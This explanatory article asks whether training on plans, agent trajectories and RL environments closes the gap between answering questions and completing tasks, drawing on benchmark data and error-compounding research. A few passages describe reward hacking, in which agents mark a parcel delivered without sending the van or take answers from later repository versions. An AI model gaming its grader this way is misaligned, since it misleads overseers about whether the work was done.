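# Can training on planning data turn language models that answer questions into agents that complete tasks?

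## What is the gap between answering questions and completing tasks?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The first popular products built on these models answered questions. The user typed a message, the model wrote a reply, and the exchange ended. Around 2023, developers also began running the same models as agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, receives the result, and then chooses again until the task ends.

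Language models that answered questions well were often poor at completing tasks. One proposed remedy is to train them on data made for this purpose: worked plans, records of agents using tools, and practice environments that reward success. Whether this is the right remedy depends on what the gap consists of and how much of it remains, since today's agents can do much that those of 2023 could not.

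### One question and one task

The question "Which flights go to Oslo on Friday?" has one answer. A model given the timetable can list the flights, and anyone can check whether the list is right.

Suppose instead that the instruction is to book a weekend in Oslo, leaving on Friday, for under 600 euros. The agent's first action is a flight search, and its first observation is a list of fares. It picks a morning flight at 180 euros return and searches for hotels. The cheapest central room costs 230 euros a night, so two nights bring the total to 640 euros, which is over budget even though no single step was a blunder. The agent has to notice this, go back to the flights, find an evening departure at 120 euros, and check that the hotel accepts late arrivals before filling in the booking forms. A form may reject its date format, or the airline's site may log it out after it has paid for the hotel.

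Here each step depends on earlier ones, so even a small error can spoil everything after it. The agent gets much of the information it needs only after it has acted, and some actions are hard to undo. The example involves two distinct abilities, planning and execution. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, such as checking hotel prices before committing to a flight. Execution means carrying out steps already decided, such as entering the date into the form.

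The model only produces text, so other software has to do the searching and clicking. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the code around it. When the model writes a request to search for flights, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. It also tracks what has happened and determines when to call the model again. The environment is the setting that responds to the actions, here the travel sites. A trajectory is the full record of a run, from the instruction to the last result.

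### How a model learns to answer, and then to act

*Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training pipeline. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge, general collection of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any document.

Many developers now add mid-training, another large training stage that uses a more selective mix of text, often with a lot of agent data. Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token. The examples are prompts with good answers for a question-answering model, but for an agent they can be whole trajectories, such as a successful Oslo booking with every search and form included.

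In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences, or they may come from a program that checks the result, a method Plaat and colleagues list as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the Oslo case, a developer could run the model on a simulated travel site many thousands of times and reward the runs that end in a valid booking under 600 euros. Developers have also used RL on checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and code, to produce reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer.

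RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution. Because it needs a score, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, treats whether gains in the first kind of work carry over to the second as the central open question.

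An agent that does well in the environment where it trained may not do well elsewhere. If the agent from the simulated travel site scores highly on that same site, it may have learned to travel on a budget, or only that the site always lists cheap fares under the third tab. A new task on the same site, such as booking a trip to Bergen, is a somewhat better test, but the agent has already practised with the tools and layout. A held-out environment is one that developers use only for testing, with its own tools, rules or observations. For example, a railway's booking system might charge for changes and return station codes where the travel site showed city names. Researchers use "transfer" to mean improvement on tasks or environments absent from the training data. Without transfer, training may still produce a useful agent for one website, but not one that can complete tasks more widely.

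### Scores from 2023

Two tests from 2023 made the gap clear. One of them, GAIA, built by Grégoire Mialon and colleagues, has 466 questions that are conceptually simple for a person but take some work to answer, such as finding a page, opening a file and combining what both contain. Each has one short factual answer, so marking is easy. People got 92% right, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 15% with plugins that let it use tools. GAIA is instructive because it looks like a quiz, but its difficulty lies in the steps between the question and the answer.

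AgentBench, by Xiao Liu and colleagues, tested models in eight interactive environments instead of quizzing them. The environments included an operating system, a database, a card game, a simulated household and a shopping site. GPT-4 performed best, completing 78% of the household tasks, but it chose the correct next step on real websites less than a third of the time. Most of the openly available models did far worse. Liu and colleagues thought better training data would help, and the proposal to train on planning data comes partly from that idea.

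These are historical figures, and neither describes a current agent.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

An agent's percentage score on one test is a poor guide to how long or complex a task it can complete. To measure this, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). This is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

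The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, begins with people. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six runs each, and reviewers check flagged runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the work. Finally METR fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success p for a task that takes a person time t. In symbols:

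p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here a reflects how capable the agent is overall, and b how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives a 50% horizon of e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by e^(−1.39/b), so the ratio between the two depends only on b. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon when b is 1.2, and about a tenth when b is 0.6.

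A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR wants long tasks to be ones that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of how well agents handle the dependent steps that separate the Oslo trip from the Oslo question.

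By this measure, progress has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

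Estimates at the top of the scale are uncertain, though. As Lee points out, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May, METR had added a warning to its results page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

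Estimated time horizons also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted slope, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable fits cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by as much as 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes agents' early progress somewhat less impressive, but not their later progress from under an hour to most of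 a working day or beyond.

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update includes much longer tasks than the old suite, according to Newsroom America, and more open-ended ones, on which models did worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

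### What agents manage in real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. Most jobs are messier. The best recent evidence on messier work comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

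In March, the agents' success rate was more than two fifths lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. By October, it was about a quarter lower. Length seems to be becoming less of an obstacle, though some of the change might come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over rather than from better models.

The kind of work affects agents' success at least as much as how long the work takes. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers broader categories from the same research, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also lists remaining weaknesses, including research judgment, software quality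 and the planning of experiments. Work that looks finished can need substantial correction by a person. A remedy aimed only at planning would not fix the other weaknesses.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a much harsher assessment. It uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate agents' 80% horizon on real internal work, meaning the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was already 4 hours. Extrapolations to current models are 33 and 41 times Naam's real-work figures.

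Naam is right that the benchmark horizon is a poor guide to ordinary office work, and METR has never presented it as one. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than the insiders whose tasks OpenAI and Google counted. According to Naam, METR put that difference at up to tenfold. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap to be explained by messier work, stricter judgement of the results and errors in the extrapolation.

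Agents also look less capable by the 80% standard than by the 50% one. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but by Naam's estimate they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The logistic curve produces this gap when b is small. Agents then fail a fair number of quite short tasks and finish many long ones, so a task's length only loosely predicts whether an agent will complete it.

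At the other extreme, agents have completed projects that few people would have attempted with them in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen. This is a single, selected demonstration, so it doesn't show how reliable the model is on average. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the same model scored 51.4%, up from 31.4% for its September predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1.

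The gap has narrowed most on well-specified work whose results a program can check, especially in software, where current agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It remains wide where the instructions are loose, where assessing the result takes judgement, or where one failure in five is too many.

### Why the two kinds of score are hard to compare

Subtracting a model's score on tasks from its score on questions does not measure the gap. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* collects some results for the two leading models of September 2026 that show why.

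| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete coding tasks as an agent | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Run business workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |

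Both models scored higher at operating a computer than on the exam, but this doesn't show that they are now better at completing tasks than at answering questions. The exam's questions were chosen for being extremely hard, so the two percentages aren't comparable. The models also had tools during the exam, so its score partly measures task completion, since looking something up before answering is itself a small task.

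Scoring differs too, because an answer is normally right or wrong, while a task can be partly completed. Test designers disagree about how much credit partial work should get. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes two opposite approaches. Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. On the main measure of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a submission with one material error, such as an invented citation, scores zero.

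The same model can score very differently on a test that counts a single attempt and a test that requires five correct attempts in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true single-attempt figure may well be lower.

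Scores also depend on the software around the model, called a harness, and on how much computing the tester allows. In the Agents' Last Exam comparison, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Before each evaluation, METR tries harnesses on a small set of development tasks and picks one that suits the model, so its figures describe the model and harness together. Even the same model can have two reported scores on the same test. Journal du Net gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, and Hindustan Times gives it 68.1%. That 3.5-point difference is as large as many of the improvements that developers attribute to a new training method.

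## What is the proposal, and what counts as planning data?

Most text on the web records finished work. A published program rarely comes with the versions its author threw away, and a travel article about a weekend in Oslo leaves out the hotels that were full. A model trained on this text gets many examples of answers and products, but few of somebody acting, seeing the result and changing course. The proposal is to create such records for training, or to build settings in which the model can practise and produce its own.

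### The missing-data argument

Liu, Yu and colleagues made an early form of the argument in *AgentBench* (2023), which reported the tests on eight environments described above. They concluded that training on code and on "high quality multi-turn alignment data" could improve agents. Their evidence was thin, since they trained no models and only compared existing ones that shared a base. Vicuna-13B, whose developers had tuned it on conversations between users and OpenAI's models, scored 0.93 overall, against 0.77 for Meta's own chat version of the same base model. But those conversations were chats, not agent trajectories. The results for code were mixed. At 13 billion parameters, the code-tuned model scored higher than the chat model on the shopping site (43.8 against 25.3) but lower in the card game (0 against 26.4).

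Later that year, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) argued more directly in *FireAct* that existing language models "were not developed for agentic usecases" and that a few examples in the prompt gave them too little to learn from. They fine-tuned smaller models on trajectories from GPT-4 instead. By 2025, developers of very large models were describing the same problem. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes long-term planning and tool use as "rare in natural data and costly to scale".

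In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a software repository the "terminal state" of a long process of planning, debugging and revision, almost none of which is visible in the code. To supply the missing process, they had a language model invent a plausible history for each of about 300,000 repositories, including a project brief, a plan for which file to write first, and a series of file reads and writes. They then replaced the invented file contents with the real ones. The actions therefore lead to working code, but the reasoning between them is still a guess at what the developers were thinking. In MIT's *Can AI really code?*, researchers asked for real data on how developers write code, including what they keep and what they throw away.

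Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, sampled about 250,000 segments of web text and found that around 14% described explicit multi-step workflows, such as the procedure for claiming back hospital costs. But instructions normally cover only the case in which everything works, and leave out the result of each step. Xu and colleagues had to use a language model to write the missing parts, including the tools, the user's requests and the tools' replies. So the argument holds in a narrower form than its advocates sometimes give it, which is that web text rarely records someone carrying out a task, even though it often describes how to do one.

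### From records to practice environments

A second version of the argument concerns practice. Its most ambitious advocates are the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* compares the situation in 2025 to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little text for any amount of computing power.

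Before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, developers fine-tuned a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect a similar change in RL, with training across thousands of environments producing models that adapt quickly to tasks they have never seen.

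Their estimate of the scale starts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose RL stage used about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. Raising the computing used for RL to the level of leading pretraining runs would multiply it by a thousand, which implies about 6,000 years of tasks, and they settle on 10,000 as the likely order of magnitude. Most of this would come from "replication training", in which a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification and a program checks that the copy behaves like the original. The arithmetic is reasonable, but it only estimates how much practice developers would have the computing to run. The prediction that this much practice would produce general skill is separate and rests on the analogy with GPT-3.

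According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly sees environments as the next step after web text and question-and-answer data. He thinks the main difficulty is building a large, varied and good enough set of them.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) accepts much of this diagnosis but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. His example is computer use, for which no large body of recorded behaviour exists. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job, so each attempt takes a long time and yields little information. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also objected to building environments for web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, teaching them each skill in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.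 This is a good objection to covering every job with its own environment, but it is weaker against Barnett and colleagues, who expect broad practice to produce the ability to pick up unfamiliar tasks.

Developers have since produced large amounts of agent data, so scarcity is now only part of the problem. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes over a million trajectories containing 30 million tool calls. Variety is still a problem. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that suitable trajectories are scarce and come from a limited set of tasks and environments. In response, its developers built more than a million runnable tasks from code repositories.

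### A delivery as a formal problem

Planning-specific data comes in four main kinds, and the same small task can be written as any of them. In the example used here, a van is in a garage, a parcel is at a depot, and the parcel has to reach a clinic.

The oldest of the four is the worked solution to a formal problem. Researchers have written such problems since the late 1990s in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description defines each possible action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and its effects, which are what the action changes. Loading the van looks like this:

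```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?v ?l))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?v) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks to be filled in with a particular parcel, van and place. The precondition requires the parcel and the van to be in the same place. The effect puts the parcel in the van and removes it from where it was. Similar definitions cover driving and unloading, and a separate file gives the starting positions, the roads and the goal.

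A program called a planner can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Here it finds a plan with four actions: drive to the depot, load, drive to the clinic, and unload. Loading first would violate the precondition because the van is still in the garage. The problem and its plan make one example for supervised fine-tuning.

An expert has to write the action definitions, but after that, generating examples takes very little work, at least for small problems. A script can change the map and the number of parcels, and the planner solves each new version. On large problems, the search can become very slow. Every step in a plan is guaranteed to be valid, unlike in most training data, but only in the world the definitions describe. If the real depot has a gate that is sometimes locked and the definitions leave out gates, no example will include one.

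### The same delivery as a trajectory

In a trajectory, the agent has to find things out as it works. If the instruction is to get the parcel to the clinic by noon, the agent first looks up the parcel and finds that it is at the depot. It sends the van, and the driver reports that the gate is locked until ten. The agent checks the driving time, finds that the van can still arrive by noon if it leaves at ten, tells the driver to wait, and confirms the delivery at 11:20. The record contains the four actions of the formal plan, along with the search, the unexpected locked gate and the change to the schedule.

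A person can produce such a record by doing the task, but developers more often use a stronger model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions with a search tool, kept the successful runs, and rewrote them as rounds of thought, action and observation. Their standard training set contained 500 of these runs. *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used no real environment for its household tasks. Instead, GPT models wrote the task, acted as the agent and simulated the house. People had to screen the results because the simulated house might behave inconsistently.

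Zeng and colleagues note that runs in real environments are authentic but cost money for tool calls and upkeep, while simulated runs are cheap but may contain invented results. For example, a model simulating the courier company could report that the parcel was loaded onto the van even though the van is in the garage.

Formal rules can catch some of these errors. In *KnowAgent*, Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) use the term "planning hallucination" for action sequences that make no sense, such as picking up an apple without checking that there is one. They had GPT-4 and human experts write rules for which actions may follow which, similar to PDDL's preconditions but looser. On question-answering tasks, they discarded trajectories that broke these rules.

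The model learns from a trajectory by imitation, usually of the agent's part alone. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the record, training reduces

L = − Σ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. The weight mₜ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for instructions and tool results. In the delivery, the model learns to write the message telling the driver to wait, but not to predict that the gate will be locked. This leaves surprisingly little to learn from. One collection of agent data in *SoFT* (2026) has 53.6 million tokens, of which the model trains on 7.3 million, or about 14%. Adding the rest is no remedy, since *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that training on tool responses as well made the final results worse.

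Successful runs alone don't show the model that other choices would have failed, and if they all go smoothly, they don't show it how to recover from a problem either. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends keeping failed attempts and the steps by which an agent got back on course. By that standard, the delivery with the locked gate is a better example than one with an open gate.

### A problem with a checker

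The next kind of data is the same formal delivery problem without the solution. The model writes its own plan, and a checker goes through it one action at a time, testing the preconditions and applying the effects, then checks whether the parcel has reached the clinic. The mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1 work the same way.

With RL on such problems, the model can find a plan that no example contained. But the training signal is much weaker, because a simple checker gives the whole attempt one score, so a plan with one misplaced step scores zero, the same as a nonsensical plan.

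A common RL method compares a group of attempts at one problem, and the model learns nothing from the group if every attempt gets the same score. If the model solves a problem with probability p, 64 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is about 27% when p is 2% and about 94% when p is 0.1%. This fits what Barber and Denain report in an article for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

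A script can generate thousands of delivery problems cheaply, but training on them also costs money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the savings from cheap tasks are illusory. They assume that each attempt at a task will soon use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. A group of 64 attempts then costs $480, and using the task five times over its lifetime costs $2,400. Spending that much on a repetitive task makes little sense if a more varied one would teach more. The argument suits a company that sells expensive tasks, and it depends on long attempts, while a four-step delivery plan takes far fewer tokens.

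### A full environment with rewards

This kind of checker receives the whole plan at once, and the problem states every relevant fact. In a full environment, the agent acts step by step and must discover the facts. The developer builds a simulated courier company with an order system, a map, a clock and drivers who send messages. The gate is locked on some mornings and open on others. At the end, a grader (a program or another language model) inspects the outcome and assigns the reward.

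According to SemiAnalysis, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. The tasks cost extra, mostly $200 to $2,000 each.

Much of the work goes into building the grader. If it only checks the status field in the order system, the agent can mark the parcel "delivered" without sending the van, and training will make it more likely to do so. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to such reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. One gave the example of coding agents that find the answer by looking at later versions of the repository.

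Environments also produce the other main form of data. Developers use the trajectories of successful runs for mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies that are behind the frontier tend to prefer using environments this way, because large-scale RL is hard to run. "Training on environments" can therefore mean RL, imitation of successful runs, or both.

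### Three claims that need different evidence

Advocates of planning data often switch between three claims. The most modest is that training on planning data improves performance on the kind of task the model trained on. Testing this means giving the delivery agent new parcels and addresses in the same simulated company. A gain supports the claim if it is larger than the gain of an identical model given the same amount of other training, since almost any extra training might help a little. The claim fails if the gain is no larger, or if the agent only got better at fooling the grader.

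A stronger claim is that the improvement transfers to an environment left out of training, such as a hospital laboratory that moves refrigerated samples and uses different commands. If the model improved only on the courier company's tasks, that would count against the claim. Chen and colleagues saw an early hint of such a limit when training on one style of question did little to improve performance on two others.

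Even a real gain in a held-out environment may have little to do with planning. In the AgentBench tests, 53% of database runs ended because the model broke the required output format, and 64% of household runs ended because it chose an action that wasn't allowed. A model that learns from trajectories to write valid commands would score higher in many environments without planning any better. To attribute the gain to planning, researchers would have to show that it persists among models that already write valid commands, or that the trained model's plans work better even when someone else carries them out.

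The most ambitious claim is that planning data closes the gap between answering questions and completing tasks. To support it, agents trained on planning data would have to complete long, loosely specified jobs outside their training environments to the standard expected of a competent person, while otherwise identical models trained without the data fell short. Continued failure on such jobs despite rising benchmark scores would count against the claim, as would evidence that models without planning data had closed the gap just as much.

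Agents don't yet meet that standard everywhere. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. That result reflects everything that went into the models, so it doesn't show how much planning data contributed. Barnett and colleagues don't go as far as the third claim. They doubt that replication training would make models competent at management, or at planning outside narrow areas of software.

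## Is planning the part that fails?

The proposal assumes that agents fail at tasks because they plan badly, but a failed run doesn't establish this by itself. Suppose the delivery agent now has forty parcels to deliver in a day. It may choose a poor route or forget to ask when the clinic closes. It may choose a good route and then, around the thirtieth stop, lose track of which parcels are still in the van. Or it may write that the van must wait until the gate opens at ten, then send the van away at nine. In each case, some parcels go undelivered, and a benchmark that checks only the outcome records the same failure.

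Only the poor route and the forgotten question are planning errors, while losing track of the parcels is an execution error. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model states the right action and then takes a different one. Training on many more example routes would help little if an agent already picks good routes but loses count of its parcels, so the case for planning data depends on how common each kind of failure is.

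### How long a task a given error rate allows

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how far an agent can get if it never plans badly and simply makes an occasional mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that p is the same at every step, that earlier results don't affect later ones, and that any mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of H steps only if it gets all H of them right, which has probability p multiplied by itself H times. The length at which it succeeds with probability s therefore satisfies

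p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6). This horizon rises to about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 at 99.9%.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
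| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is nearly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same improvement could raise accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point that a developer might dismiss as noise. Scores on short questions can thus seem to level off while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

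The formula also offers an explanation other than planning for the gap between questions and tasks. An agent that answers 99% of questions correctly but completes only half of its 69-step tasks may be just as reliable on each step as on each question, since it must get all 69 steps right to complete a task.

All three assumptions fail in practice. Agents can often repair a mistake, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If an agent errs on one step in 100 but catches and fixes nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is one in 1,000, and its horizon is about 693 steps instead of 69. An agent can easily retype a date that a booking form rejects, but it can't easily undo a non-refundable hotel booking.

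Steps also differ in difficulty. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) is 0.32. Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon for OpenAI's agents was much less than a third of their 50% horizon. Failures in real work seem to cluster in certain tasks rather than fall evenly across all steps, perhaps because those tasks include a step the agent can't do.

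The assumption that earlier results don't affect later ones is the one that Sinha and colleagues tested directly.

### Following a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues took the planning out of the task to measure execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the right reply is −7. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs.

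They tested two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy on each step would have been at most 95.5%. That is well below its accuracy on the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

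Larger models kept going for more turns, although turn 50 requires no more knowledge than turn 1. Sinha and colleagues then split the task up. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers without keeping a total, and at adding two numbers from the prompt. When they had to add each new number to their own previous total, accuracy fell slowly, and it fell fastest when they also had to look up the numbers. So the hard part was keeping an up-to-date record while doing something else.

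Sinha and colleagues use this result to dispute *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues that tested reasoning models on increasingly long versions of simple puzzles. The models eventually failed, and the paper concluded that their reasoning was less real than it looked. But the models had followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong. A model without a plan would not usually start so well, and the running-sum results show that a model can fail this way even when it is given the whole plan.

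The test is harsh in that the models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning, whereas an agent normally reasons before it acts.

### Why mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because a long conversation is harder to process, whatever it contains. Sinha and colleagues also suspected what they call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make a mistake after seeing its own earlier mistakes.

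They separated the two effects by replacing the model's answers before turn 100 with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error didn't count against it. When the history contained no errors, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. The smaller models lost some accuracy, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, and the largest models were affected too.

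Pretraining is a plausible reason. A model that has learned to write the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a list of wrong totals with another wrong total. The same tendency helps when the prompt contains good examples.

Some remedies did little. Prompting models to check their previous total before each step helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context and the models then collapsed sooner. The Qwen models made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly. Deleting old turns worked much better, but it suits this task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. On a delivery round, deleting early turns might remove the clinic's closing time, which the agent still needs.

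Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or, because the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, the models may have approached each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The difference matters here because the remedy would be training under the first explanation and managing the model's input under the second.

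Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. Sinha and colleagues found the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, handled more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

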